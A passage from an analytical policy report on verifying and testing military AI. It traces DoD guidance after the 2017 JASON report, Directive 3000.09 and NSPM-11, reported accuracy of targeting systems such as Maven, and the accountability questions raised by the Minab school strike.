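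Verification is also limited by the size of the network. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are especially hard to verify. The contest's main test of image-classifying transformers used two deliberately shrunken ones with at most 76,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Verifiers also have bugs. The winner returned one incorrect answer in the main part of the contest, and the fourth-place tool returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

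### Consistency in current models

Nobody can verify a large current model as a whole, so evaluators have to sample its behavior. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four variants that keep the task the same but, for example, rename the people, reorder the clauses or rearrange the picture. The researchers asked each model each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

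The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, falling only from 97.8 to 92.4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent.

Some drop is inevitable when a single error in sixteen tries counts as a failure. If Astra's errors had been random, a single-try score of 97.8 percent would have produced a perfect run only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it tended to fail the same questions every time. This helps engineers, since repeatable faults are easier to find than intermittent ones.

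The variants test fragility directly, without an adversary. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failures had them on just one of the four variants. Success on one version was therefore weak evidence of success on another that looks the same to a person. Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same variant, much as attacks carry over between networks, so a second supplier's model may be a poorer check on the first than it seems.

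Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to repeat a question.

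About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Target recognition, the use that JASON returned to most often, is a visual task.

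## What the Defense Department did about AI engineering and testing after 2017

JASON wanted DoD to support a discipline of AI engineering and to test learned systems with methods suited to them. DoD has since moved toward both, but JASON's influence is harder to establish because several groups made the same case at about the same time and DoD's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cite the report.

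### Research and engineering advice

DARPA began working on part of the problem before JASON published its report. In August 2016 it announced Explainable AI, a program to build models whose decisions people could understand. It added Assured Autonomy in 2017, to check learning systems while they run, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception in 2019, to develop defenses against adversarial examples. The timing of the later programs is consistent with JASON's advice having shaped them, but a DARPA official had briefed JASON in 2016, so either group could have influenced the other.

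*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (Cofer et al., 2020) describes an Assured Autonomy project that came close to JASON's proposed hybrid of a neural network and a conventional supervisor. The network used a camera to estimate how far an aircraft had strayed from the centerline, and separate monitors could stop the aircraft if the estimate looked untrustworthy. The design suits taxiing because stopping is usually safe.

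Robert Richbourg of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises DoD, warned about the limits of deep learning in *It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon* (2018). The title refers to the experiment that JASON had cited as evidence. The experiment was already famous among researchers, so the reference alone doesn't show that he relied on JASON.

The Software Engineering Institute, a DoD-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the closest match to JASON's recommendation 2. *AI Engineering* (Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, 2019) sets out eleven practices for development teams, including building in checkpoints so that someone can later trace and justify a decision, and connecting components loosely so that engineers can replace a model when the data change. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sponsored the institute to lead a national initiative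 on AI engineering.

JASON may have had some influence on the eleven practices. But JASON borrowed its account of engineering from Mary Shaw, who is at Carnegie Mellon, as is the institute, so both may simply have drawn on the same tradition. By Shaw's standard the practices are good craft rather than mature engineering, because a team can use them to organize its work but not to predict what a trained network will do.

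### The five ethical principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for military AI and urged DoD to cultivate AI engineering as a field. On February 21, 2020, DoD adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The table compares these principles, and the weapons directive DoD issued three years later, with JASON's ilities. The "equitable" principle, which commits DoD to minimizing unintended bias, has no counterpart on JASON's lists.

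| JASON's term | Five principles (2020) | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Covered, within "defined uses" | Testers assess it under realistic conditions |
| Accountability | Covered: personnel remain responsible for the AI | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Verifiability | Partly: auditable methods and documentation | Verification of hardware and software |
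| Attackability | Partly: security is one element of "reliable" | Tests against adversaries who adapt |
| Fragility | Not named | Tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" |
| Debug-ability | Partly: personnel can detect bad behavior and switch the system off | Engineers must be able to correct bad behavior quickly |
| Evolvability | Not named | Tests that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI on new data |
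| Maintainability | Not named | Partly: monitoring, and retesting after changes |

The limit to "defined uses" matters most for fragility. If DoD defines a target-recognition system's use as operating in desert daylight, the system can satisfy the principle and still fail in snow. The limit is sensible when the buyer controls where the system is used, but an enemy has a strong incentive to push it outside those conditions.

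In a 2022 analysis, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that the principles were too broad for engineers. For example, "reliable" combines safety, security and effectiveness, which a contract has to address separately. CSET also found that DoD's guidance left out robustness, and noted that robustness might count as one of the "-ilities" of systems engineering. Systems engineers commonly use the term "-ilities", so CSET's use of it is not a sign of JASON's influence either.

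### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense filled several of these gaps in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on January 25, 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it mostly made a vague review process usable, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

The military services and defense agencies must follow the testing rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, no matter how DoD buys them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

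The senior review is much narrower. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems, such as those that defend bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

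A weapon's intended use, rather than its software, can therefore determine whether it needs the review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The military could field the same network, with the same errors, with or without approval from three senior officials.

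The directive goes further on retraining than the principles did. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. After initial operational testing, each change requires tests to show that it has not degraded "critical safety features". These requirements reasonably address JASON's point that AI models need frequent updates, and the worry that an update can break something else.

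But part of the retesting procedure suits conventional software better than neural networks. DoD's test director can order extra tests for any new or revised "operating state", meaning a change in the status of the system. A weapon might have states for searching, tracking and firing. Retraining its target-recognition network could change which vehicles it identifies as tanks without changing any of these states. The required retesting of safety features would reveal the change only if testers had counted the ability to tell tanks from other vehicles as a safety feature.

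Like the JASON report, the directive contains no numerical pass marks. But it does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

### Manuals, toolkits and outside studies

DoD followed the directive with more detailed advice for testers. In December 2024 it issued Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in early 2025 a guidebook on the earlier tests that developers run. Its Responsible AI toolkit includes Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for project teams. Its questions include whether the team has tested the system against natural and adversarial changes to its inputs, gradual drift in the data, and deliberate misuse, and how the team has tested maintainability. These are the right topics, and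 the checklist covers more of JASON's ilities than the principles do. But a team can answer every question truthfully and still have a poor system, because the checklist sets no required scores.

In *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies committee declined to recommend how DoD should use machine learning. It thought the technology was changing too fast for solid, specific advice, and that its general recommendations would apply regardless. The committee also repeated JASON's central argument that an auditor can't judge a neural network's safety by reading its code.

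A second committee worked on the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which covers uses where an error could cause serious harm. Its instructions included the question of what it means for a system that relies on machine learning "to be correct". The sponsors asked for a research agenda and ruled out recommendations. These terms are closer to JASON's view of an immature field than to Shaw's picture of professional engineering.

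### Results from military systems

JASON had no failure rates from military systems. A few have since become public, but without the number of trials or the full test conditions.

The clearest case is an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. Patrick Tucker reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) that developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent.

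This is the kind of brittleness JASON warned about, and the falsely high confidence score made it worse, because an officer who saw a low score might have checked the image again. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That diagnosis is fair, but it does not help a commander who has to change sensors in the middle of a war. The episode also shows that testers can expose the problem with an ordinary test, without understanding the network's parameters, if they change the conditions.

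Maven, a system in wider use, began in 2017 as a program to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Yet one operator estimated that he could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

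These figures are more than two years old, and Maven's current accuracy may be quite different. They still show why a single accuracy score is a poor basis for deciding whether to field a system. A commander could reasonably use a system that is right 60 percent of the time to suggest where an analyst should look, but it would be unacceptable if an analyst with 45 seconds per target simply approved what it found.

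### The dispute over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed the basis of DoD's AI policy in January 2026. In his department-wide *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he told officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. He also told them to remove obstacles to rapid fielding in areas including test and evaluation. He wrote that the department must accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

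The argument for this view is based largely on the war in Ukraine. Hegseth said the lesson of that war was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" when he announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. DoD wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

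In JASON's terms, Hegseth was putting evolvability ahead of reliability and verifiability. That can be rational, because if an enemy changes its camouflage or jamming every month, a test that takes six months measures performance against methods the enemy no longer uses. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a similar point in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months.

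President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. In it, he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also required AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". On paper, this is stricter than DoD's principle that AI should be reliable within defined uses. The memorandum also bars suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which gives DoD more control over updates.

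The memorandum is in force, but much of it requires officials to write other documents. DoD had 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. Defense and intelligence officials had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI to the White House. Neither appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the best public guide to what DoD requires of autonomous weapons.

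In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that a 90-day rewrite allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons, but he wanted Congress to protect the role of human judgment.

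Anthropic, a DoD supplier, refused to let the department use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling frontier AI "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. A company has little commercial reason to say this about its own product, so the judgment deserves some weight, but Amodei gave no error rate. DoD was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such weapons.

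Both camps need good information about failures, because fast fielding improves a weapon only if someone notices its mistakes, records them and changes the system. DoD has weakened the office best placed to help, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. For 2027, the Pentagon proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same year's request, the administration sought $55 billion for the group that develops autonomous systems, up from $225 million, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*.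 The test office still has the same duties under the directive, but it will have fewer people and many more weapons to examine.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a partial remedy in its draft of the annual defense bill, which would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could provide the failure data that JASON lacked. The House Armed Services Committee drafted its own program for reporting AI incidents. Both were still committee proposals, and the Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons.

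### The strike on a school in Minab

The war with Iran made accountability a practical problem. Maven, by then a Palantir system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

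Nobody has shown publicly that a neural network misidentified the school. NOTUS reported that the US military had labeled it a military facility, apparently because of old data. If so, the error was in a record of the building's use, and a perfect image classifier might not have prevented the strike. Better software verification would not have helped either. This would be a validation failure, meaning that the whole process, including its data and people, did not do what its users needed.

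To test the separate charge of over-reliance on AI, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the building, how old that information was, who received the warnings, and how long the approving officer had to check. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That average is not the time spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets in advance. But it helps explain why critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

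A DoD official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. Assigning them responsibility for a strike doesn't explain what caused it. The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human has always been in the loop. But the directive doesn't require this. Subject to review, it allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

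The directive may not have applied to Maven's role, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven helps people choose targets rather than firing at them. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Until such a rule takes effect, DoD can apply the directive's tests to a drone without applying them to the software that produced its target list.
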